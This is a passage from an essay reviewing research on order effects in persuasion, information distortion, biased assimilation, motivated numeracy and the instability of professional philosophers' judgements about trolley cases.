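The explanation already given for chunked arguments is that a careful reader forms an opinion at the end of the first block and defends it against the second. A label helps because it marks where one side ends and the other begins. A mixed series of supporting and opposing arguments has no such stopping point, so a careful reader probably keeps revising her opinion as she reads, as in the belief-adjustment model, and the last revision is still fresh when she answers. A less motivated reader may stop paying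 attention partway through a mixed series, and the later arguments would then hardly affect her.

Suppose Ada, a careful reader, starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and each of the six arguments about the town's charge would move her by 10 points if she had no opinion yet. She reads the supporting block first and reaches 80. She now has a view, so she gives each opposing argument only half its normal weight and finishes at 65. If she reads the opposing block first, she falls to 20 and finishes at 35. The 30-point gap comes entirely from discounting the second block. If the same arguments were mixed and unlabelled, she might never form a view firm enough to make her discount the others, and any remaining order effect would need another cause, such as the last argument being freshest in her memory.

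Two features of this result limit how far it can be generalised. First, it is a comparison between more and less motivated readers, so "more susceptible to recency" could mean that careful readers showed strong recency while the others showed none, or that the others showed primacy and careful readers showed little of either. In the second case, thinking harder about mixed arguments would have reduced order effects. Second, chunking, as Petty and colleagues defined it, combines grouping with labelling. An editor who wanted to reduce order effects would need to know which matters, because it is easy to remove the labels from a two-sided article and much harder to interleave the arguments so that they still make sense.

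The two measures of motivation complement each other. Experimenters can randomly assign people to a relevant or an irrelevant version of a topic, so a difference between the groups must come from the topic's relevance. They can't assign need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking, and people who score high on it tend to differ in other ways. In the sample tested by Mozuraitis and colleagues, for example, need for cognition correlated at 0.39 with verbal ability, so an apparent effect of one could partly be an effect of the other.

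### Mock jurors and online reviews

Saul Kassin, Marisa Reddy and William Tulloch had found this pattern for chunked arguments in 1990, in a study of mock jurors. Participants watched a 45-minute interrogation of a murder suspect, who insisted that she was innocent but told an imperfect story. One side's lawyer interpreted the tape before it began, and the other side's lawyer gave the opposite interpretation afterwards. Jurors high in need for cognition tended to give verdicts in line with the first interpretation, while those low in it followed the second.

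The tape came between the two arguments, so the first lawyer could influence what the jurors noticed as they watched, while the second could only ask them to reinterpret what they remembered. A hesitation may look like guilt to a juror who has just heard the prosecution, but like fear to one who has just heard the defence. The careful jurors may have judged the second argument fairly against the tape as they had seen it, which is different from hearing two complete cases and discounting the second.

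Consumer research has partly replicated the 2001 results. Lingyun Qiu and Weiquan Wang reported in 2011 that readers high in need for cognition were influenced more by the online product reviews they read first, and readers low in it by the reviews they read last. In two experiments, Pang and Qiu (2016), in *Effect of Online Review Chunking on Product Attitude*, then compared reviews grouped into positive and negative with ungrouped reviews. For people with high motivation to think, the effect of grouping depended on whether the positive or the negative reviews came first. This fits the 2001 results, which suggest that grouping should help whichever side careful readers see first. For people with low motivation, grouping simply made attitudes to the product worse. This is harder to explain, because if grouping changes which end of the series influences these readers more, it should help the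 product in one order and harm it in the other.

Mozuraitis and colleagues found that need for cognition had no significant influence on the order effect. Each of their 32 students read four arguments for and four against compulsory voting, and the same for genetic engineering in food production. The supporting arguments came first on one topic and the opposing ones first on the other. Each side filled one page on a screen, and the students could not turn back. This is close to the chunked format, so primacy would be expected from earlier work among students with a high need for cognition, and recency among the rest.

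This is weak evidence against the earlier findings because there were so few participants. The estimate was slightly in the direction those findings predict, but its margin of error was wide. Going by the published figures, the data are consistent with the order effect shifting about one point towards primacy, on the seven-point attitude scale, between people with a fairly low and a fairly high need for cognition. The order effect in the whole sample was only half a point.

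Mozuraitis and colleagues also suggest an explanation based on the content of the arguments. Each of their opposing arguments countered a particular supporting argument. For example, one supporting argument was that compulsory voting makes the winning party represent the whole population, and the opposing argument was that people forced to vote will vote at random. Whichever side comes second then looks like a point-by-point rebuttal of the first, which may impress all readers regardless of how much they enjoy thinking. In Qiu and Wang's reviews, by contrast, the praise and criticism concerned different features of a product, such as its appearance and its battery life.

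Verbal ability, measured by tests of vocabulary and reading comprehension, did seem to matter in this experiment. Students with low scores showed recency: their attitudes moved about one point further in favour when the supporting arguments came last. Those with high scores showed no order effect and recalled the two sides more evenly. If this holds up, it is more encouraging than the findings on motivation, because it would mean that some readers combine the two sides instead of defending the first or following the second.

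However, the size of the recency effect depends on how it is measured. Across the whole sample, attitudes fell by an average of 0.45 points when the supporting side came first and rose by 0.05 when it came last, which gives the half-point difference. But the final attitudes were almost the same, at 4.18 and 4.28 respectively. Most of the difference in change came from the starting attitudes, which happened to be 4.63 and 4.23. Subtracting the starting attitude is a reasonable way to allow for such imbalances, but a group that starts unusually high by chance will tend to score a little lower the second time, whatever it reads. The result on verbal ability uses the same change scores, so it needs testing in a larger experiment before anyone relies on it.

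Most of these studies presented arguments in blocks, and several found that people who think more are more prone to primacy with this format. Far fewer have tested whether the effect reverses for mixed arguments, with more thought leading to more recency.

### Asking for an opinion halfway through

If primacy comes from an opinion formed after the first block, asking people for their opinion at that point should strengthen primacy, because people who have put a view into words have something definite to defend. Lund, who found primacy on every topic, asked people for their attitudes between the two sides.

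A mock-jury experiment tested the idea directly and found no support for it. According to Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022), the experimenters asked some jurors partway through the trial which way they were leaning. They predicted that this would strengthen primacy and weaken recency, but it did neither. Overall, the results tended towards recency. When evidence of guilt came first and evidence against guilt came last, 32% of jurors convicted, compared with 40% when the presentation was balanced. Perhaps the jurors treated a leaning as provisional and didn't feel bound by it.

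By contrast, three recent experiments on supporters of homeopathy, published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* and involving 1,124 people in all, suggest that interim questions do matter. The order effect on belief occurred only when participants were asked an interim question about their trust in the science. That question concerns the reliability of a source of evidence, so a person who has just answered it may feel obliged to treat the rest of the material accordingly. The jurors were asked which way they leaned on the verdict, and answering that commits a person to much less.

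Together, the two results suggest that the content of an interim question matters more than simply being asked one. If an interim question can cause an order effect, an experimenter who asks one to track people's opinions may produce the effect she is trying to measure. Similarly, when Tubbs and colleagues gave auditors two conflicting items, order affected only those who had to give a judgement after each one. Ordinary readers don't usually stop halfway through an article to rate their trust in its sources, so studies without interim questions are a better guide to how they behave.

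### From opposing blocks to the premises of one argument

All of these experiments change the order of two opposing sides. Many arguments, especially in philosophy, instead use a series of premises to reach one conclusion. The evidence that careful readers give too much weight to the first of two opposing blocks doesn't support the same claim about the early steps of such an argument, because the two cases differ in the features that seem to drive the results.

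Consider an argument with three premises: the town's charge would reduce traffic, less traffic would make buses faster, and faster buses would help poorer residents. It concludes that the charge would help poorer residents in this way. Suppose Ben gives the first premise a probability of 80%, the second 80% if the first is true, and the third 80% if the first two are true. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. As with Bayes' rule, a consistent reasoner gets the same product whatever order he takes the premises in.

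No premise in this argument opposes another, so Ben has no second side to discount. The whole argument resembles a single block, and the experiments on chunking provide little evidence about order within a block. The auditors tested by Tubbs and colleagues showed no significant order effect when all the evidence pointed the same way. But each piece of that evidence counted for something without the others, so an auditor who rejected one of four favourable reports would still have three. If Ben rejects one premise of the argument about buses, the other two no longer establish its conclusion.

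Order might still affect Ben in other ways. If the argument opens with a conclusion he dislikes, he may examine every premise with suspicion. If the conclusion comes last, he may already have accepted all three premises and find it awkward to take any back. He may also fail to notice how small doubts add up, and feel 80% sure of the conclusion because he was 80% sure of the last step he read. The experiments with opposing blocks provide only indirect evidence about these possibilities. Ben's suspicion of the premises resembles information distortion, a separately studied effect in which people read new evidence as more favourable to the option they currently prefer than a neutral reader would.

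Two of the block experiments used material somewhat more like the premises of an argument. In the mock-jury study by Kassin and colleagues, an early statement changed how people understood a later piece of evidence, as a definition at the start of an argument can change what its later steps mean. In the study by Mozuraitis and colleagues, each argument on one side was a reply to a particular argument on the other, as an objection is a reply to a particular premise. An exchange of premise, objection and reply is also more like Petty and colleagues' unchunked format than their chunked one, which would suggest that careful readers should watch for recency in such exchanges. But even in the unchunked format, Petty and colleagues reordered arguments for and against a policy, each of which a reader could assess by itself.

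No published experiment seems to have reordered the premises of a single argument and measured how far readers came to believe its conclusion. The nearest finding is that participants were more convinced by arguments in a logical order than by the same arguments in a different order. Macmillan's *Characteristics of the Message*, a textbook chapter, cites this as evidence that a strong message must be comprehensible. The result may reflect how easily participants could follow the arguments rather than any extra weight given to early or late steps, since people who can't follow an argument have little reason to accept it. Psychologists who study deduction do change the order of premises, but they usually measure whether people draw the valid conclusion from premises they are told to assume, not whether people are persuaded.

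A proper test would need an argument whose premises make equal sense in several orders, with the conclusion in the same place each time. Participants would rate the conclusion once, at the end, and then rate how probable they found each premise given the others. If the conclusion ratings differed between orders but the premise ratings didn't, the order would have affected how people combined the premises. If the premise ratings differed as well, the order would have affected how convincing people found the premises.

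## Experiments on how people handle evidence against a view they have formed

A reader who keeps her early verdict despite later evidence may have judged a new objection weaker than a neutral reader would, given it little weight, found a real fault in it, or stopped paying attention before reaching it. Her final attitude doesn't show which of these happened, so researchers have to ask people how they judge each piece of evidence.

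### Measuring information distortion

In the 1990s, the psychologist Edward Russo and his colleagues developed a way to measure information distortion, the biased interpretation of new evidence in favour of the option one currently prefers. DeKay (2015) describes it in a review of the field, *Predecisional Information Distortion*.

A control group first rates each item without having a favourite. Suppose the items compare two backpacks, and the scale runs from 1 (strongly favours backpack A) to 9 (strongly favours backpack B). The control group rates the information about pockets 5.2 on average, which is close to neutral. A separate group then chooses between the backpacks. They read one item at a time, rate it on the same scale, and say which backpack is ahead before seeing the next item.

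The researchers then compare the two sets of ratings. A chooser who has A ahead and rates the pockets at 4.0 has shifted the item 1.2 points towards A, and one who has B ahead and rates them at 6.5 has shifted it 1.3 points towards B. The distortion is the average of these shifts, here 1.25 points. Shifts away from the chooser's favourite count as negative, so ordinary disagreement about pockets should average out to roughly zero.

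Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found that people distorted information both when they had been given a reason to prefer one option beforehand and when they developed a preference only during the task. *Predecisional Distortion of Product Information* reports distortion even when nobody had asked the participants to choose. This distortion was about twice as large as the better-known kind that follows a choice, when people justify the option they have already chosen.

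Differences in people's tastes could look like distortion under this method. Someone who likes light bags may put A ahead because of its weight and then also like its thin straps, and the comparison with the control group would count this as distortion. To address this, DeKay and his colleagues had the same people rate the items in a separate task that involved no choice. The distortion still predicted what people chose. The researchers also included items identical for both options, such as two apartments that each had "tasteful, newly renovated interiors". People read even these as favouring whichever apartment was ahead.

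Repeatedly asking people which option they currently favour might also create the effect, as interim questions sometimes seem to do in persuasion experiments. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* reports an experiment in which 223 people made risky choices, some without the interim questions. Removing the questions did not significantly change the final choices.

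### Placing one item first

If people interpret later items in favour of whichever option is ahead, the order of the items can decide their choice. Suppose one item favours backpack A by 2 points, another favours B by 2 points, and four are neutral. Ada reads the item favouring A first and the one favouring B last, and she shifts every item after the first by half a point towards the backpack that is ahead. The neutral items extend A's lead from 2 points to 4, and the last item then cuts it by only 1.5, to 2.5. Ben reads the items in reverse, shifts them in the same way, and finishes with B ahead by 2.5. In both cases, 2 of the 2.5 points come from the neutral items.

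Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006), in *Leader-Driven Primacy*, studied choices between backpacks, winter coats and restaurants. They used the first information about a pair of brands to put one in the lead. When the two brands were equally attractive overall, people became more likely to choose the one that had started ahead. The same happened when one brand was inferior, and when the experimenters did not ask people to name a leader. In a third study, the effect shrank when people concentrated on each brand as a whole rather than on its separate features.

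Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006), in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, showed that order can even lead people to choose an option they would otherwise judge to be worse. DeKay reports that changing the order typically moves the share of people choosing an option by 20 to 30 percentage points, and that this primacy effect arises partly because people distort later items. Paying people for accuracy does not remove the distortion. Having them study detailed descriptions of the features before they began to choose did remove it, presumably because they settled what each feature was worth before they had a favourite to protect.

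Professional experience protects only partly against distortion. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* reports substantial distortion in both professions, though less among auditors. The distortion was only a little smaller when the decisions concerned their own work. Salespeople choosing between two restaurants distorted the information by an average of 1.37 points on a nine-point scale. Holding the professionals accountable for their decisions reduced distortion somewhat among salespeople but not among auditors. According to Newswise, Carlson and Russo also found the bias in students and prospective jurors judging trial evidence.

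The result for auditors is puzzling, because auditors in the tests of the belief-adjustment model showed recency or no order effect. The difference may come from the kind of evidence used. Tubbs and colleagues gave their auditors items that clearly pointed one way or the other, while Russo's method uses fairly ambiguous items, which a reader can easily take as supporting whichever option is ahead. If this is right, ambiguous evidence after a clear start should favour primacy, and clear evidence against the early view should favour recency.

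Doctors do not fit the pattern so well. In the studies DeKay reviews, physicians choosing between two diagnoses marked down the evidence for the trailing diagnosis but barely marked up the evidence for the leading one. Their final judgements showed recency in one study and no order effect in another. DeKay suggests that this may be because the experimenters asked the doctors several questions about each late item but only one about the early items as a group.

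In most of these experiments, people compare two options, but a reader of an argument often has just one claim to accept or reject. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) studied people evaluating a single option and found that an initial disposition still affected how they read later information.

*Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies in which people evaluated information in favour of the option they preferred. Their preferences had no effect on which information they looked for before choosing, and most said they had tried to get a balance of good and bad. People therefore do not seem to protect the option they prefer by avoiding information about it, and a balanced reading list would not have removed this bias.

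### Arguments that come to agree with each other

Russo's participants received their information one item at a time. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, gave students a whole legal dispute to read and measured how their ratings of the arguments changed as they reached a verdict. In the invented case, a software company called Quest sues an investor, Jack Smith, for libel after he posted a gloomy message about it on the internet, its share price collapsed, and it went bankrupt.

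The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether Smith acted out of spite and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, to which libel law applies, or a telephone system, to which it does not. Before hearing about the case, the students rated similar claims about unrelated companies and people on a scale from −5 to 5. They rated the claims again after giving a verdict on Quest and Smith.

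The main analysis covers 48 students, of whom 26 sided with Quest and 22 with Smith. Three quarters of them rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5, although the group had split almost evenly. On a scale where positive numbers favour Quest, those who later sided with Quest started at an average of 0.37 and the others at −0.20. Afterwards the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Holyoak and Simon call this movement a coherence shift.

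Some of the match between people's ratings and their verdicts would occur without any bias, since people who find more of Quest's arguments convincing ought to decide for Quest. It is harder to explain why ratings of separate arguments became correlated. Whether the internet resembles a newspaper has no bearing on whether Smith was spiteful, yet the correlation between ratings on these two points rose from 0.03 before the case to 0.47 afterwards. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, only 2 were significantly positive before the case, compared with 20 afterwards.

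The shift also came early. Holyoak and Simon told some of the students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, but to say in the meantime which way they were leaning and rate the arguments. Their ratings had already shifted about as far as they would, and only their confidence rose after that. This shows that the shift can occur before people commit to a final verdict. It does not show that the shift comes before any preference, because the students had just stated a leaning, and 24 of the 30 kept to it.

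A later experiment in the same paper gives better evidence about cause. Holyoak and Simon varied the information bearing on one disputed point, which changed the verdicts. The students' ratings of the other points shifted too, including points with little or no connection to the one that had changed. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* adds that when people changed their preferred decision in a legal case, their evaluation of the facts changed to match. People therefore seem to keep adjusting their reading of the evidence to fit whatever they currently think.

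They may not notice themselves doing this. In a small follow-up with a week between sessions, Holyoak and Simon asked 18 students to recall the ratings they had given before they knew about the case. Those who sided with Smith had started at an average of −0.30 but remembered −1.32, which was more favourable to his side. Quest's supporters remembered their average almost exactly. The difference between the groups just missed statistical significance, so it needs a larger test.

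### Mixed evidence on capital punishment

All these participants formed their preference during the experiment. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the best-known study of people who already have a strong opinion, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 24 who firmly supported capital punishment and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. For each study, the students read the result first, then the methods, some criticisms and the researchers' replies.

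Students on each side found the study that agreed with them better conducted and more convincing. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. The online appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports an exact replication with 118 people recruited online. The table shows how convincing each group found the two studies, on a scale from −8 to 8.

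| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, replication | Opponents, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study suggesting deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| Study suggesting no deterrence | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The more famous claim, that the students ended up further apart, is based on their own estimates of how far they had moved. After reading both studies, supporters of capital punishment said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of it, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it. A student who has just read one study she thinks good and another she thinks poor may well report that she is more convinced, even if she would answer a question about capital punishment the same way as before.

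Later researchers measured change by subtracting people's attitudes before reading from their attitudes afterwards. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that used this measure has found polarisation. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) describes polarisation as real but infrequent. Both can be true because a few individuals can move to extremes without the averages moving apart. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and it was associated with the change that people reported.

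Guess and Coppock make a further criticism that applies to both measures. Everyone in the 1979 study read the same mixture of evidence, so there was no comparison group for measuring its effect. In their own version, 686 people (the count given in *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)*) were randomly assigned to read two studies that supported deterrence, opposed it or were inconclusive. Reading two studies in favour of deterrence, rather than two against, raised belief in it by about one point on a seven-point scale. The increase was almost the same for supporters and opponents of capital punishment.

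The mixed evidence did not push the two sides apart either. Both supporters and opponents who read one study on each side believed in deterrence slightly more than their counterparts who read two inconclusive studies. The difference was 0.28 points among supporters and 0.30 among opponents, but only the second was statistically significant.

Guess and Coppock ran similar experiments on gun control, with 2,122 people, and on the minimum wage, with 1,169. The gun control evidence had little effect on anyone, while the minimum wage videos clearly moved opinion in the direction they argued for. Opinions on the minimum wage became somewhat more spread out in one of the groups that saw a video from each side. This can happen when some people respond more than others, even if nobody moves against the evidence.

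This reassuring result has limits. Guess and Coppock, whose participants read fairly dry material alone, speculate that evidence might drive people apart where the two sides insult each other. *Confronting Core Issues* describes an experiment that used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against the political positions each participant cared about most. Only contentious and vitriolic arguments produced polarisation.

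### Thought without new evidence

People's attitudes can also become more extreme when they read nothing. In an experiment that Sadler and Tesser published in 1973, participants listened to a supposed partner who came across as either likeable or unpleasant. Some then spent a few minutes thinking about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who thought about the partner liked the likeable one more, and the unpleasant one less, than those who were distracted. Abraham Tesser later found similar effects with other topics and reviewed them in *Self-Generated Attitude Change* (1978).

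The comparison was between people who thought and people who did not, so this polarisation does not depend on anyone's estimate of how much they had changed. Tesser's explanation was that people have beliefs about how the features of a given kind of thing are related, and that as they think, they bring to mind further details that fit their first impression and reinterpret or drop those that don't. This is close to a coherence shift, except that the material comes from the thinker's own memory.

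It also suggests another reading of the capital punishment study. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* proposes that just thinking about the topic may be what changes people's attitudes in such experiments. If so, the two studies on deterrence might have affected the students mainly by making them think about the topic for half an hour. Thinking without new evidence may be harmless when a person already knows a lot that she hasn't yet considered. But if she can predict that ten minutes' thought will make her surer of whatever she now believes, she should not treat the extra confidence as support for the belief.

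### Whether better reasoners rationalise more

If people use their reasoning to defend a view, those who reason best might be the most biased. Taber and Lodge found something like this in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). They asked political science students to judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action as fairly as they could. The students rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent longer on the opposing ones, mostly arguing against them. When they could choose what to read, they tended to choose sources that agreed with them, unlike the people choosing between products.

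The students' attitudes became more extreme, mainly among those who held strong views to begin with and those who knew most about politics. Taber and Lodge asked about attitudes before and after the task, so they recorded actual change. But they did not compare the readers with similar students who had only thought about the issue, so some of the change could have come from thinking alone, as Tesser described. The result for strong views is also hard to reconcile with Guess and Coppock's data, in which people with extreme starting positions still moved towards the evidence, if they moved at all. Guess and Coppock did not measure political knowledge, so they could not test the result for those who knew most about politics.

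The idea became much better known through Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results that is easy to misread. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* explains the trap with this example:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 | 75% |
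| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Someone who compares 223 with 107 will conclude that gun control makes crime worse. The correct comparison is between the shares in the last column, which participants have to work out themselves, and it favours gun control. The experimenters can swap the labels so that the same numbers favour the other side. The task is unusually informative because it has a correct answer, which can be welcome or unwelcome to the same kind of person depending on the labels.

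People with high numeracy (skill with numbers) did much better than the rest when the table was about a skin cream. When it was about gun control, they did better mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were about 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited them than when it did not, compared with 25 points among the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues argued that everyone accepts a welcome first impression, but only a numerate person can find the mistake in an unwelcome one, a pattern they called motivated numeracy.

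Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, tested 746 Western Europeans with a table about immigration. People's politics influenced their answers, but the study did not find that the highly numerate were more polarised. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the original study using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand class the result of this replication as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among the studies that did not find the effect.

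Kahan and Peters answered the early failed replications by arguing that a fair test needs a large sample of typical Americans, which small samples of volunteers do not provide. The Cultural Cognition Project (2017), Kahan's research group, also questioned whether one of the early studies was a convincing replication. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed their test to meet the objection about samples. They used a representative panel of 2,355 Americans, after checking with one of the original authors that it was suitable, and kept the original numbers in the table. Each person saw a table about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

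People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were more accurate, but by the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics (the estimated interaction was 0.002). On gun control, the original topic, the gap was larger among people with below-average numeracy (19 points) than among the rest (2 points), though this difference was not statistically significant.

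Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent team that had replicated the original finding, in Australia, six that had failed to and three that had mixed results. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), a preregistered study of about 1,500 people, was one of the six failures. Given this record, and given that the largest test was designed to satisfy the original authors, it is unlikely that skill with numbers generally makes people more partisan in reading data. The partisan bias itself has been replicated much more consistently. It may partly reflect the difficulty of the task, since *Motivated Numeracy* (Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson, 2023) found that the bias dropped significantly when people were given a simpler version of the problem.

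The failed replications tested numeracy, which is an ability, so they do not settle every version of the claim that thoughtful people rationalise more. Need for cognition is a liking for effortful thought, and Taber and Lodge studied political knowledge. None of the numeracy experiments varied the order of the evidence, so they do not overturn the finding that people who think more are more prone to primacy when arguments come in labelled chunks. Surveys sometimes show sharper political divisions among people who know more, but such a pattern can have explanations other than motivated reasoning, as *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* notes of opinions on immigration.

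### When closer scrutiny is reasonable

Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. Suppose Ada is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and Ben is 90% sure that it doesn't. Both think that half of all studies on the subject are sound and always reach the right answer, while the other half are worthless and equally likely to reach either answer. They both read a study that finds no deterrence. By Bayes' rule, Ada should think there is a 17% chance that the study is sound, and Ben should think there is a 64% chance.

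These two people are reasoning perfectly, yet they show the biased assimilation that Lord and colleagues found. Ada should still lower her belief in deterrence from 90% to 75% after reading the study. If she dismissed it and stayed at 90%, she would be making the dogmatist's mistake. Once she has lowered her belief to 75%, a second, independent study that finds deterrence should return it to 90%. Guess and Coppock also observed roughly this combination of biased ratings and movement towards the evidence, so their results give no strong reason to call the participants irrational.

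In 2008 Kelly went further and defended selective scrutiny. A person who looks harder at unwelcome evidence may find real faults in it, as his example of Cebes and Socrates illustrates. Scientists likewise check surprising results more thoroughly than expected ones. If both of the studies on capital punishment had real weaknesses, supporters and opponents would each tend to find those in the study that went against their view. The 1979 data give this some support. After seeing only the results, students on both sides reported moving in the direction of each study, and they reported moving apart only after reading the methods and criticisms. In the replication, however, people reported moving apart after seeing only the results.

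This defence has a problem. Suppose Ada thinks there is a 50% chance that an argument against her view contains a flaw, and that she would find the flaw half the time if it existed. If she finds one, her probability that the argument is flawed rises to 100%. If she looks and finds nothing, it should fall to one third. She has a 25% chance of finding a flaw, so the average of her possible final probabilities is 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33.3%, which is 50%, where she began. A perfect Bayesian therefore cannot expect scrutiny to favour her own side, because a failed search should make her more confident in the opposing argument. People who scrutinise selectively and are usually reassured are probably not making this adjustment when they fail to find a flaw.

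Kevin Dorst replies to this in *Rational Polarization* (2023). Ada knows what to conclude when she finds a flaw, but when she finds none, it is unclear how much that should worry her, because she can't be sure how easy a flaw would have been to spot. Dorst argues that with such ambiguous evidence she may reasonably lower her probability by less, say to 40%. The average then becomes 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 40%, or 55%, and repeated searches will tend to favour her view. On his account, she can foresee this drift and still expect each search to make her beliefs more accurate. A critic would say that 40% is too high. The disagreement is about whether a person can be blamed for responding wrongly to her evidence when she doesn't know the right response.

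Scrutiny explains some of the experiments better than others. It fits Taber and Lodge's students, who spent longer on arguments they disagreed with. It could also explain part of the partisan gap in reading tables, since it is sensible to check a surprising answer. But when Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for what people already believed about the policy, a welcome answer still raised accuracy by 8 points, so surprise alone does not seem to have made people check.

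Closer scrutiny does much less to justify information distortion. Both apartments had the same renovated interior, which had no hidden flaw. A defender could say that a good apartment is likely to have been renovated well, so the same description could indicate a better interior in one apartment than in the other. This might justify a small shift in judgement, but not choosing an option that people would otherwise judge to be worse. Nor does scrutiny explain why, in Holyoak and Simon's experiment, opinions about the internet and newspapers came to agree with opinions about Smith's motives. Careful reading might have exposed a weakness in either argument, but it gave people no reason to make their views on both favour the same side.

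## Studies of professional philosophers

Most participants in the experiments on motivated reasoning had no special training in assessing arguments. Professional philosophers have this training, and many of them teach and write about the cases researchers use to study moral judgement. If expertise can protect judgements from order effects, it should do so in this group. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman ran the two main tests of this idea, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) and a larger study in 2015.

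Both studies used trolley cases, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In Switch, a bystander can divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, she can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path, which will kill him. In Drop, which matters mainly in the 2015 study, she can pull a lever that drops a person into its path.

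Most philosophers think flipping the switch is permissible but pushing the hiker is wrong. The Doctrine of the Double Effect could explain the difference. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect of pursuing it. In Push, the hiker's body stops the boxcar, whereas the death in Switch does nothing to save the five. Drop is like Push in this respect, but the agent does not touch the victim.

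### The 2012 study

The participants were about 270 philosophers with graduate degrees in the subject, academics from other fields, and people without an advanced degree. They rated how morally good or bad each action was on a seven-point scale. Some scenarios had the same structure as Switch or Push but a different setting, such as a motorboat, a hospital or a burning building.

In Schwitzgebel (2011), in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, the results for these pairs appear as the share of people who gave both actions the same rating:

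| Group | Same rating, Switch type first | Same rating, Push type first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Other academics | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a specialism in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order of the cases in a pair affected philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's. The same was true of two other kinds of pair. One compared a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who hits a girl, and the other compared snatching away a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer him one's own.

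The effect runs mostly in one direction. As Schwitzgebel (2012) describes it, people who see Push first say that pushing is bad, then that flipping the switch is similarly bad. People who see Switch first say that flipping the switch is fine, but they don't go on to approve of pushing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman propose that people try to make their second verdict consistent with their first, and succeed only when the second verdict is the weaker one.

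After judging all the cases, the participants said whether they accepted certain general principles. Among philosophers who had seen Switch before Push, 62% endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suspected that philosophers who happened to judge the two cases differently then rationalised this by endorsing a principle that justified the difference, which those who judged the cases alike had no need to do.

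Such rationalisation would be a serious problem for moral philosophy, because case judgements are supposed to test principles. But the evidence for it was uneven. Order affected philosophers' views on a principle about moral luck, which is relevant to the drunk-driving cases, but not on one about acts and omissions. The order of the drunk-driving cases also affected endorsement of the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which has nothing to do with drunk driving. Rationalisation wouldn't explain that effect, and chance can produce such results when researchers test many combinations.

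### Time to reflect

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave philosophers a better chance to avoid the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had doctorates, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. The philosophers included 104 professors who specialised in ethics. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

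A random half of the participants were instructed to reflect by considering arguments for and against the answer that first attracted them, and how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. After reading each case, they had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer, with no time limit after that, and the text stayed on the screen. A philosopher who knew the trolley literature could easily have used the time to think of Push while looking at Switch, which would have removed most of the difference between seeing Switch first and seeing Push first.

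The table shows the average ratings for philosophers and non-philosophers together. The last column gives the difference between the two positions as a fraction of the typical spread in people's ratings (Cohen's *d*).

| Case | Badness when first | Badness when second | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Ratings of Switch changed most, from the good side of neutral to slightly on the bad side. Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% of the time when it came second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%.

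Asking people to reflect roughly doubled their median response times, from 49 to 98 seconds on the first case and from 34 to 66 seconds on the second. It also changed their judgements. They judged Push and Drop more harshly, and the share who rated their two cases equally fell from 54% to 39%. But the order of the cases affected their verdicts about as much as it affected everyone else's. *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen's defence of philosophers' use of such cases, reports that among philosophers told to reflect, about 23% rated Push and Switch equally when Switch came first and 39% when Push came first.

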